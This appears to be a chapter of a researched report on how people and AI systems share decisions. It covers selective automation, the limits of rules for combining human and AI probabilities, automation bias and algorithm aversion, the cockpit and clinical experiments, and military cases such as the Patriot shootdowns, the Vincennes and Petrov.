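A person who combined the two correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her. In the best-fitting version, *b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88, and radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. So the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and double-counted evidence from the X-ray that both had examined.

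The two mistakes don't cancel out. If the analyst in the truck example gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and her own odds full weight, her estimate would rise from 83% to 90%, when it should fall to 71%. In 22.5% of the assessments in the experiment, double-counting would be expected to move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and in these cases the AI's advice did make radiologists less accurate.

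Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should read each X-ray for one common finding, assuming a radiologist's time costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, they should instead work with the AI in most cases when a missed diagnosis is expensive.

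CheXpert dates from 2019, and a better system would change these proportions. But greater accuracy alone would not stop people from double-counting. Alex Moehring, one of the experimenters, suggests in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker AI could sometimes help a team more if it used information the human had not already seen.

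### Assigning cases with one curve

There are too many possible arrangements of people and AI for an organisation to test them all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) presents a method that requires measuring only one curve. It applies to decisions with two possible answers and to an AI whose probabilities are calibrated, which means, for example, that the answer is yes in 70% of the cases to which the AI gives a probability of 70%.

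The curve, *V*(*x*), is the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing the AI's probability *x*. If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The best accuracy available for a case is therefore

*W*(*x*) = max{*V*(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*}

For example, the table divides the bank's 1,000 applications by the probability of default, and the bank's model still makes 900 correct decisions. Suppose the bank measures *V* by having its officers judge past applications, and the officers find the model's doubtful cases harder than the rest.

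| Probability of default, *x* | Applications | Correct if the model decides | Correct if an officer sees *x* and decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 686 (98%) | 658 (94%) | Model approves |
| 15% | 40 | 34 (85%) | 32 (80%) | Model approves |
| 54% | 150 | 81 (54%) | 102 (68%) | Officer |
| 90% | 110 | 99 (90%) | 88 (80%) | Model refuses |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 880 | 921 |

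If officers decide every application with the model's help, the bank does worse than if the model decides alone. The bank does best of the three if officers decide only the 150 applications near 50% and the model decides the rest, and officers then read 85% fewer files.

If people used the AI's probability *x* correctly, their accuracy would never fall below the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, because they could always adopt the AI's answer. Automation improves accuracy only because people sometimes do worse than that in practice.

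The shape of *V* also determines how much to tell the people who decide the remaining cases. Suppose *V* is 70% at both *x* = 0.4 and *x* = 0.6, but 66% at *x* = 0.5. Officers who see whether each case is at 0.4 or 0.6 will be right 70% of the time, compared with 66% if they are told only that the cases average 0.5. When the curve bends upwards like this (is convex), full disclosure is best. If it bends downwards, for instance because people stop making an effort when the AI seems sure, a vaguer signal can produce better decisions.

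All of this assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the AI arrived at it or which other cases are in the pile. The assumption usually fails when the person and the AI share information. In the extreme case, where their information is identical, a person told "50%" can only guess if the AI's estimate for that case is 50%. But if the 50% is an average of cases the AI puts at 100% and cases it puts at 0%, the person can tell which kind each case is and will always be right.

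### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on true-or-false statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o supplied the probabilities without internet access, while participants could search the web. In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on screen, and the researchers used these judgments to estimate *V*.

When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added something. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they were less accurate than the AI alone. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%, but this had only a small effect on accuracy. The main problem was overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information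 would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would raise it by only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, had trusted the AI too little.

In September 2024, 2,000 other people tried five arrangements based on the curve. GPT-4o alone was 73.3% accurate.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
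| People decide everything and see one of three levels (likely false, uncertain, likely true) | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The last arrangement achieved synergy, but nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they kept added 0.2 points to accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.44). When a person had to decide every case, assistance raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and showing the probability as one of three levels worked as well as showing the exact figure.

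The curve from the first experiment predicted the accuracy of all five arrangements to within 1.6 points. This is good evidence that the method works in this setting, where people's judgments and the AI's were only weakly correlated. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for radiologists or imagery analysts, whose judgments are probably more correlated with the AI's because they look at the same images.

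#### With a 2026 model

The method can also estimate the effect of a better AI without new participants, if *V* stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, on 5,000 of the statements. Sol alone was 86.4% accurate. Under the best division of cases, people would still decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but accuracy would rise by only about 0.4 points. If people decided every statement with Sol's probability on screen, accuracy would fall to 83%.

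Even the 0.4-point gain may be an overestimate. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. People's advantage over GPT-4o probably came partly from searching the web, which Sol could also do. In a bank or an intelligence agency, people may keep an advantage for longer if they have information the AI doesn't have.

### What no rule can guarantee

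Measuring *V* takes time and requires cases with known answers. It would be simpler to combine the person's and the AI's probabilities with a sensible rule, such as averaging them or trusting the more confident of the two, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such rule is safe in every setting.

In their theorem, two or more agents each give a calibrated probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A collaboration strategy is a fixed function that turns these probabilities into a yes or a no. It is *reliable* if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. It is *non-collaborative* if it adopts the same agent's answer whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. (When that agent's probability is exactly ½, the strategy must either always answer yes or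 always answer no.) They prove that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

A small example based on their proof shows how a sensible rule can fail. A model and an officer estimate the probability that each of 32 applicants will repay.

| Applicants | Outcome | Model's probability | Officer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Repay | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | Default | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | Repay | 100% | 40% |

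Suppose a loan officer and an AI model each estimate the probability that 32 applicants will repay, and the bank approves anyone more likely than not to do so. Both are calibrated. The model gives 90% to 30 applicants, of whom 27 repay, and 100% to the other two, who both repay. The officer gives 40% to five applicants, of whom two repay, and 100% to the other 27, who all repay. If the bank trusts whoever is more confident about each applicant, it approves everyone and makes 29 correct decisions. The model alone also makes 29, and the officer alone makes 30. Suppose another 32 applicants repay in the same pattern, but with the model's and the officer's probabilities swapped. Over all 64, the bank makes 58 correct decisions by trusting whoever is more confident, while the model and the officer would each make 59 alone. Averaging the two probabilities also gives 58.

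The bank could avoid these errors if it recorded both partners' estimates together with the outcomes. It would see that every applicant with one estimate of 90% and one of 40% defaulted, and by refusing them it would get all 64 right. Calibration doesn't show what happens when the partners disagree, because it describes each partner separately.

The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that needs no such knowledge. Synergy is still possible in a particular setting, as are rules based on joint records or on errors known to be independent. Selective automation can fail in some settings, so an organisation needs evidence from its own cases before using it. The theorem makes an exception for a rule that always follows one partner unless the other is completely and justifiably certain, and being 95% sure is not enough. For example, a bank could let its model decide and allow officers to override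 only obvious errors, such as an income entered with an extra zero.

Peng and colleagues proved the result only for fixed rules that aim to maximise the number of correct yes-or-no decisions. When the goal is an accurate probability, scored by squared error, the average of the partners' probabilities is never worse than the less accurate partner's.

### Where the method strains

#### Miscalibrated AI

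The *V* method assumes that the AI's probabilities are right on average. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an organisation can recalibrate them using cases with known outcomes, and can keep doing so if conditions change slowly. A sudden change is more dangerous. If a recession raises the default rate in the bank's safest group from 2% to 10%, the bank will automatically approve 70 bad loans in that group instead of 14, without an officer reading the files. The bank will discover these defaults, but it won't learn whether the applicants the model refused would have repaid, so it can't recalibrate their probabilities unless it lends to a few of them at random.

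Deliberately overstating the AI's confidence is not a good solution to people's under-response. An organisation could show 100% whenever the true figure is 75% or more, hoping that people will follow the AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this would give 74.7% accuracy in the fact-checking task if people took the figures at face value. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for showing the true figures.

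#### Rare disasters

If the AI puts the chance of an attack at 0.1%, an automatic all-clear is right 99.9% of the time, and a method that maximises accuracy will almost never send the case to a person. But if a missed attack does more than 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the all-clear is the wrong decision. The method can account for this if *V* measures expected loss instead of accuracy. Similarly, with the lending costs used earlier, the bank should refuse applicants with a 15% risk of default, even though approving them would be right 85% of the time.

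The harder problem is a lack of data. The radiology experiment included 324 patients, but too few had AI predictions above 80% to measure performance in that range reliably. If 0.1% of cases are attacks, an organisation would need about 30,000 cases to observe 30 attacks. Tests may not fill this gap, because people might respond differently to a real warning. For the rarest events, the choice between human and AI has to rest partly on judgment about what each could miss.

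#### Adversaries who change the cases

Peng and colleagues proved their theorem by constructing cases on which a given rule fails. An enemy can construct such cases too. If software clears every truck that it gives less than a 5% chance of being a launcher, the enemy can experiment with disguises until the software gives its launchers a 2% chance. The launchers will then never reach an analyst, even one who would have recognised them at once. The AI's past calibration doesn't protect against this, because it was measured on trucks that nobody had disguised to fool it. Fraudsters create the same problem for a bank when they learn what improves their score in its credit model.

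Neither the radiology experiment nor the fact-checking experiment included an opponent, so their results can't show how much less accurate selective automation would be against one. One defence is to send people a random sample of the cases that the AI would otherwise decide alone, without showing them its answer. This uses up some of the time that automation saves, but an opponent can't be sure of avoiding human review, and the organisation can find out if its model starts to fail.

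## Automation bias and inattention

Requiring a person to approve an AI's recommendations works only if that person notices the wrong ones. Psychologists studying cockpit automation in the 1990s found that people often miss an automated system's errors, even when the correct reading is on the screen.

### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy and the available evidence warrant. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act on a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a loan officer overlooks a forged payslip in a file the model scored as safe. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice, as when an analyst marks a truck as a launcher because the software labelled it one, although the footage plainly shows that the truck is carrying a crane.

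*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an example from finance that involved ordinary software rather than AI. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches because of a faulty accounting system. Officials believed the system, even though a software fault was a far more likely explanation than hundreds of separate thefts.

Complacency is the habit of checking a system too little because it seems to be working well. It can go unnoticed for years if the system makes no mistakes. Trust is the expectation that a system will perform well, whereas reliance is behaviour, so an officer who distrusts a model may still follow it because she has three minutes for each file.

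Heavy reliance on automation can also be correct. F/A-18 fighter pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they could. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the Navy instructs pilots in its flight manual to stay "out of the loop" during the launch but monitor it closely.

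A harder case is an aid that is right 95% of the time but whose advice the user cannot check. If she always follows it, she will act on all its mistakes, but this alone does not make her biased. She can't tell which 5% of the advice is wrong, so if she rejected some of it at random, about 95% of what she rejected would be right.

The answer changes if the 95% does not apply to the analyst's decision. If the aid correctly judges 95% of launchers and 95% of civilian trucks, but only one truck in five is a launcher, a flagged truck is a launcher only 83% of the time. This is below the 91% required under the earlier targeting weights, so an analyst who marks every flagged truck is relying on the aid too much, though the mistake is her superiors' if they ordered her to do so.

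### The cockpit experiments

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named these failures in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without regard for how it will affect the people who work with the system. Automation bias is a form of misuse, and algorithm aversion is a form of disuse.

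The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied misuse in a series of experiments with NASA. In *Automation*, Skitka describes one in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others.

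| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid increased the total number of correct responses. Students who had it made about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the events it handled correctly, and about six fewer on the other 12. But if missing one of those 12 events meant a crash, pilots would be safer without the aid.

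The students relied on the aid when the gauges contradicted it, even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

In another of Skitka's studies, 70 students read about an aircraft whose computer and gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and were told how reliable each source was. The students generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people in the simulator followed wrong instructions mainly because they did not look at the gauges, rather than because they looked and still believed the computer. But a written scenario shows readers both readings and gives them time to compare the two, which a cockpit may not.

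### Why people stop checking

Checking a system's output takes effort, and when the system is usually right, most checks find no errors. An officer who reviews 50 files a day from a model that is 99% accurate will encounter one error every two days on average. It is hard to keep looking carefully for errors this rare, and each correct answer makes the next check seem less necessary.

A run of correct answers can affect specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still dropped from 82%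 with correct suggestions to 46% with wrong ones.

Time pressure leaves less opportunity to form an independent judgment. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people had two and a half seconds to identify targets from a simulated drone. They were right 50% of the time when a fast AI gave a wrong cue and 61% of the time when a slower AI did. The sample is small, and the slower AI was also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speed and accuracy.

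People may also feel that the system has taken over responsibility. In Skitka's simulator, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Mosier, Skitka and Heers found in 1998 that airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so it may just be that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

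Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help. Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs, all students, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. Baker and colleagues simulated group decisions by combining the answers of eight people at a time. When the fast AI was wrong, the groups were only 74% accurate because their members tended to make the same mistakes. With the slower AI, whose wrong cues caused less similar mistakes, the groups were always right.

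### The accuracy paradox

As a system becomes more accurate, a larger share of its remaining errors can go undetected. If *A* is the system's accuracy and *q* is the share of its errors that people catch, then

undetected errors per decision = (1 − *A*)(1 − *q*)

Greater accuracy reduces the first factor, but it may increase the second by giving people less reason to check.

Suppose that each of a lending model's errors costs the bank $1,000 and that checking a decision takes $40 of an officer's time. A check catches half of the errors and never changes a correct decision. If the model's accuracy is *A*, each check saves an average of (1 − *A*) × ½ × $1,000, which is more than $40 only if the model is less than 92% accurate. The table shows the results over 1,000 decisions if the officer checks only when the model's accuracy is below that threshold.

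| Model's accuracy | Errors | Does the officer check? | Undetected errors | Cost of errors and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Yes | 50 | $90,000 |
| 94% | 60 | No | 60 | $60,000 |
| 97% | 30 | No | 30 | $30,000 |

When accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, the share of errors that go undetected doubles, and more errors get through in total. But the bank's costs fall, so the officer is right to stop checking. If an error cost $10,000 instead, checking would still be worthwhile at 94%, and even at 97%. The officer might stop anyway, because she has to do the checking and the bank bears the loss.

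Better systems can also make errors that are harder to spot. If an improved model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, its remaining mistakes are more likely to look plausible, and an officer who checks as carefully as before will catch a smaller share of them.

People rely less on an AI tool when they see it make more errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed at one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants could then bid for the chance to use it and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of failures rose. People who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who cared only about their average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. So participants adjusted in the right direction but by too little,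 and most undervalued the tool.

### The recruiter experiment

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, provides early evidence that better AI can reduce human effort. In its theoretical model, a recruiter can follow the AI or spend effort *C* to find out for certain whether a candidate is good. She investigates only if the AI's signal leaves her with a probability between *C* and 1 − *C* that the candidate is good. A more precise AI produces fewer doubtful cases, so she investigates less often. Joint accuracy is perfect if the AI is useless, because she always investigates, or if the AI is perfect, but it is lower in between.

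To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and pick the candidates with strong mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a mathematics test. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was 75% accurate, one that was 85% accurate, or one that was almost always right, and told them how accurate it was. The results below cover the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

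| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85%-accurate AI, but they did not open significantly more of the application's sections.

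The evidence that this improved their decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI scored 0.21 points higher, a borderline significant difference (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless called the results "clear and striking" in 2026.

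The table also implies that recruiters corrected about half of the 85% AI's errors and nearly all of the 75% AI's. This would be a dramatic case of the accuracy paradox. But people who, working alone, were right only 72% of the time are unlikely to have caught nearly every error the 75% AI made, which is another reason for caution.

The economist Jason Collins (2024) doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as with different percentages, so the wording could have caused the effect. He notes that the AI with 85% accuracy would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten percentage points if it had worked alone. For this task, an employer would have done better to use that AI without recruiters than to give them a less accurate one to keep them alert.

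### Wrong answers from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

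In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected scores only in those three cases, the gap there was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

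The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect physicians losing the help of correct recommendations rather than being harmed by wrong ones. Other experiments have compared wrong AI advice with no AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below its level without AI.

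*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested management consultants on a business problem designed with misleading data that the AI was likely to get wrong. Consultants solved it 84% of the time without AI and 60–70% of the time with it, as Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in Big Think. The experiment dates from 2023 and used GPT-4.

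A stronger model might solve that problem, but the physician trial's results depend less on the model because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians. Physicians who also saw accuracy warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. In both trials, half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong. People using late-2026 models would probably see errors far less often, but they might also be less prepared for them.

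Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what physicians do when the chatbot is wrong.

#### Does fluent output make the problem worse?

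A language model can present a wrong answer as confidently as a right one and give reasons for it. Readers who take clear writing as a sign of careful work may trust the answer too much. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer either as a bare label or as a fluent paragraph, and none of the trials above did this.

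Written explanations can also make errors easier to find. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment, physicians were better at correcting a model's errors when its diagnosis came with an explanation of the reasoning. But the studies cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* show that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The effect probably depends on whether the explanation contains something the reader can check.

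Omissions are harder to notice in a summary than in Skitka's simulator, where the gauges still showed events that the aid failed to announce. If a language model summarises a 200-page loan file and leaves out a lawsuit against the borrower, nothing in the summary shows that it is missing. The officer can find the omission only by going back to the file, which the summary was meant to avoid.

### The Patriot shootdowns

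The US Army's Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar, identifies them and fires interceptors at threats. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it, and in semi-automatic mode, a person must order each launch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units killed three people by shooting down two coalition aircraft that the system had misidentified, one of them a British Tornado.

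Kahn and colleagues trace the errors to how the Army organised the work. The Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training emphasised drills over judgment, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged confidence in it. John Hawley, an Army researcher who studied the incidents, said the result was a culture of "trusting the system without question".

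In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator approved the launch against a misidentified aircraft. This was a commission error with a human in the loop, but it is less clear that the operator was biased. Firing may be reasonable when a missile appears to be approaching and there are only moments to check. However, where most aircraft are friendly, even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms, and the Army could have planned for this before the war. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that a chain of human and machine failures had caused the incidents, and that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the mission.

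The Navy's AEGIS system has similar automatic modes, but the Navy uses it differently. Several sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. It also told them to assume that an aircraft was hostile if it did not identify itself and time was short.

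This approach did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the AEGIS cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had received warnings of an attack. Later analysis found that AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. Their error was the opposite of that of the Patriot operators, who had accepted wrong information from their system.

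The two cases show that the same kind of technology can fail in opposite ways, but not which service's approach is safer. The incidents happened 15 years apart under different conditions, and Patriot crews also had to defend against ballistic missiles, which leave less time to deliberate. A fair comparison would require counting how often each service's crews correctly held fire or stopped a mistaken launch.

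## Algorithm aversion and reliance on AI among soldiers

The Patriot operators who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 trusted their system when it was wrong. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, which is rejecting an algorithm's advice more than its accuracy warrants.

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reported five forecasting experiments and gave the phenomenon its name. Participants first saw a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

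The same habit can be algorithm aversion with one model and automation bias with another. Suppose a loan officer who is right 80% of the time accepts half of all advice that contradicts her, and nothing in the files helps her tell good advice from bad. With the 90%-accurate model from the earlier example, contradictory advice is right in 180 of 260 cases, or 69%. She should accept all of it, so her habit is algorithm aversion. If the bank switches to a 70%-accurate model, contradictory advice is right 37% of the time (assuming independent errors). She should then reject all of it, so accepting half is automation bias.

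Scholars disagree about whether algorithm aversion or overreliance on AI is more common among soldiers. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume, with little evidence, that commanders will rubber-stamp targets recommended by AI. He argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

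### The *Vincennes* and Petrov

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. In their account, the AEGIS system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. But AEGIS supplied these readings for sailors to interpret. It did not identify the aircraft as an airliner or recommend holding fire, so the sailors had no recommendation to reject.

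One sailor also reported a military code. The investigators thought he had probably picked it up from a different aircraft, at the airport the airliner had just left, because he had not moved his equipment's range setting. If so, he trusted a reading from the wrong aircraft. The investigators pointed to stress and said the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. There is little sign that the crew made this terrible mistake because they distrusted a machine.

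On September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the warning and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, because the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) retells the case as an example of human judgment, drawing on the defence writer Paul Scharre.

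Petrov could not be sure at the time that the alarm was false, but he had good reasons to suspect it. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

A hypothetical example shows how strong such reasons can be. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and the satellites detect every real attack but also raise a false alarm one day a year. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1 in 270. If one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, and false alarms always show only a few, the chance falls to about 1 in 27,000.

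The outcome of a single decision is a poor test of algorithm aversion. Petrov's reasoning would have been just as good if the missiles had been real, though the result would have been far worse. It is better to ask whether the person had good grounds for rejecting the output, given the system's record and the other evidence available. Petrov did, but the *Vincennes* crew had no good grounds for reporting that the aircraft was descending, because their own consoles showed it climbing.

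### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected people's reliance on AI to depend on how much they know about it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it and that people who know a little would overestimate it, much as beginners tend to overestimate their own understanding (the Dunning-Kruger effect). They expected people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should.

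A 2022 survey covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised on five aircraft, with feedback after each, and then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more that were partly hidden.

After most of these ten judgments, participants saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right, and how well tested its source was. Some sources were described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and others as still being tested. Each recommendation was a sentence on the screen, and the experiment used no working AI.

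Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate varied with their AI background, an index that combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. The rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for people with the most.

Participants changed their answers more often in response to a human analyst than an AI when the source was well tested, but more often in response to an AI when the source was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may see even an unfinished algorithm as better than an untrained person.

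#### What the curve measures

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve's low starting point as algorithm aversion and its peak as automation bias. But the curve shows only how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. Someone who rarely changes an answer may be ignoring good advice or may have been right to begin with.

Another of their results is better evidence that AI background helps. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

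It is also unclear how much participants should have relied on the advice. It was designed to be wrong half the time, so anyone who followed it blindly relied on it too much and could expect to do no better than by tossing a coin. Participants could not discover this, because they received no feedback after the practice rounds. Given what they knew, it was reasonable to give some weight to an AI that had supposedly passed extensive tests.

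On their own, participants did little better than chance in practice, identifying an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ at this task. A later experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, gave a reason to expect a difference.

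### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues considered why officers might show more or less automation bias than civilians. Officers might rely on AI more because war requires fast decisions and many of them lack technical knowledge of AI, or less because their training covers the limits of equipment their lives could depend on.

In May 2025 the researchers gave the aircraft task to 236 of the 529 cadets in a compulsory course on international relations, who received a small amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

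| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Countries | Nine | United States |
| Average age | 22.1 | 22.8 |
| Women | 57% | 28% |
| Education in science or engineering | 36% | 59% |
| AI background index (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |

Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than civilians but less convinced of its accuracy. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

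#### Two sets of switching rates

Kahn and colleagues give two different pairs of figures for how often participants changed their answers. Their summary tables give 23% for civilians and 14% for cadets, while their discussion of the results gives 11.6% and 6.5%. The lower figures are about half the higher ones, possibly because they count only changes in one direction, such as from right to wrong. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference, so neither pair is a safe estimate. In both pairs, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians.

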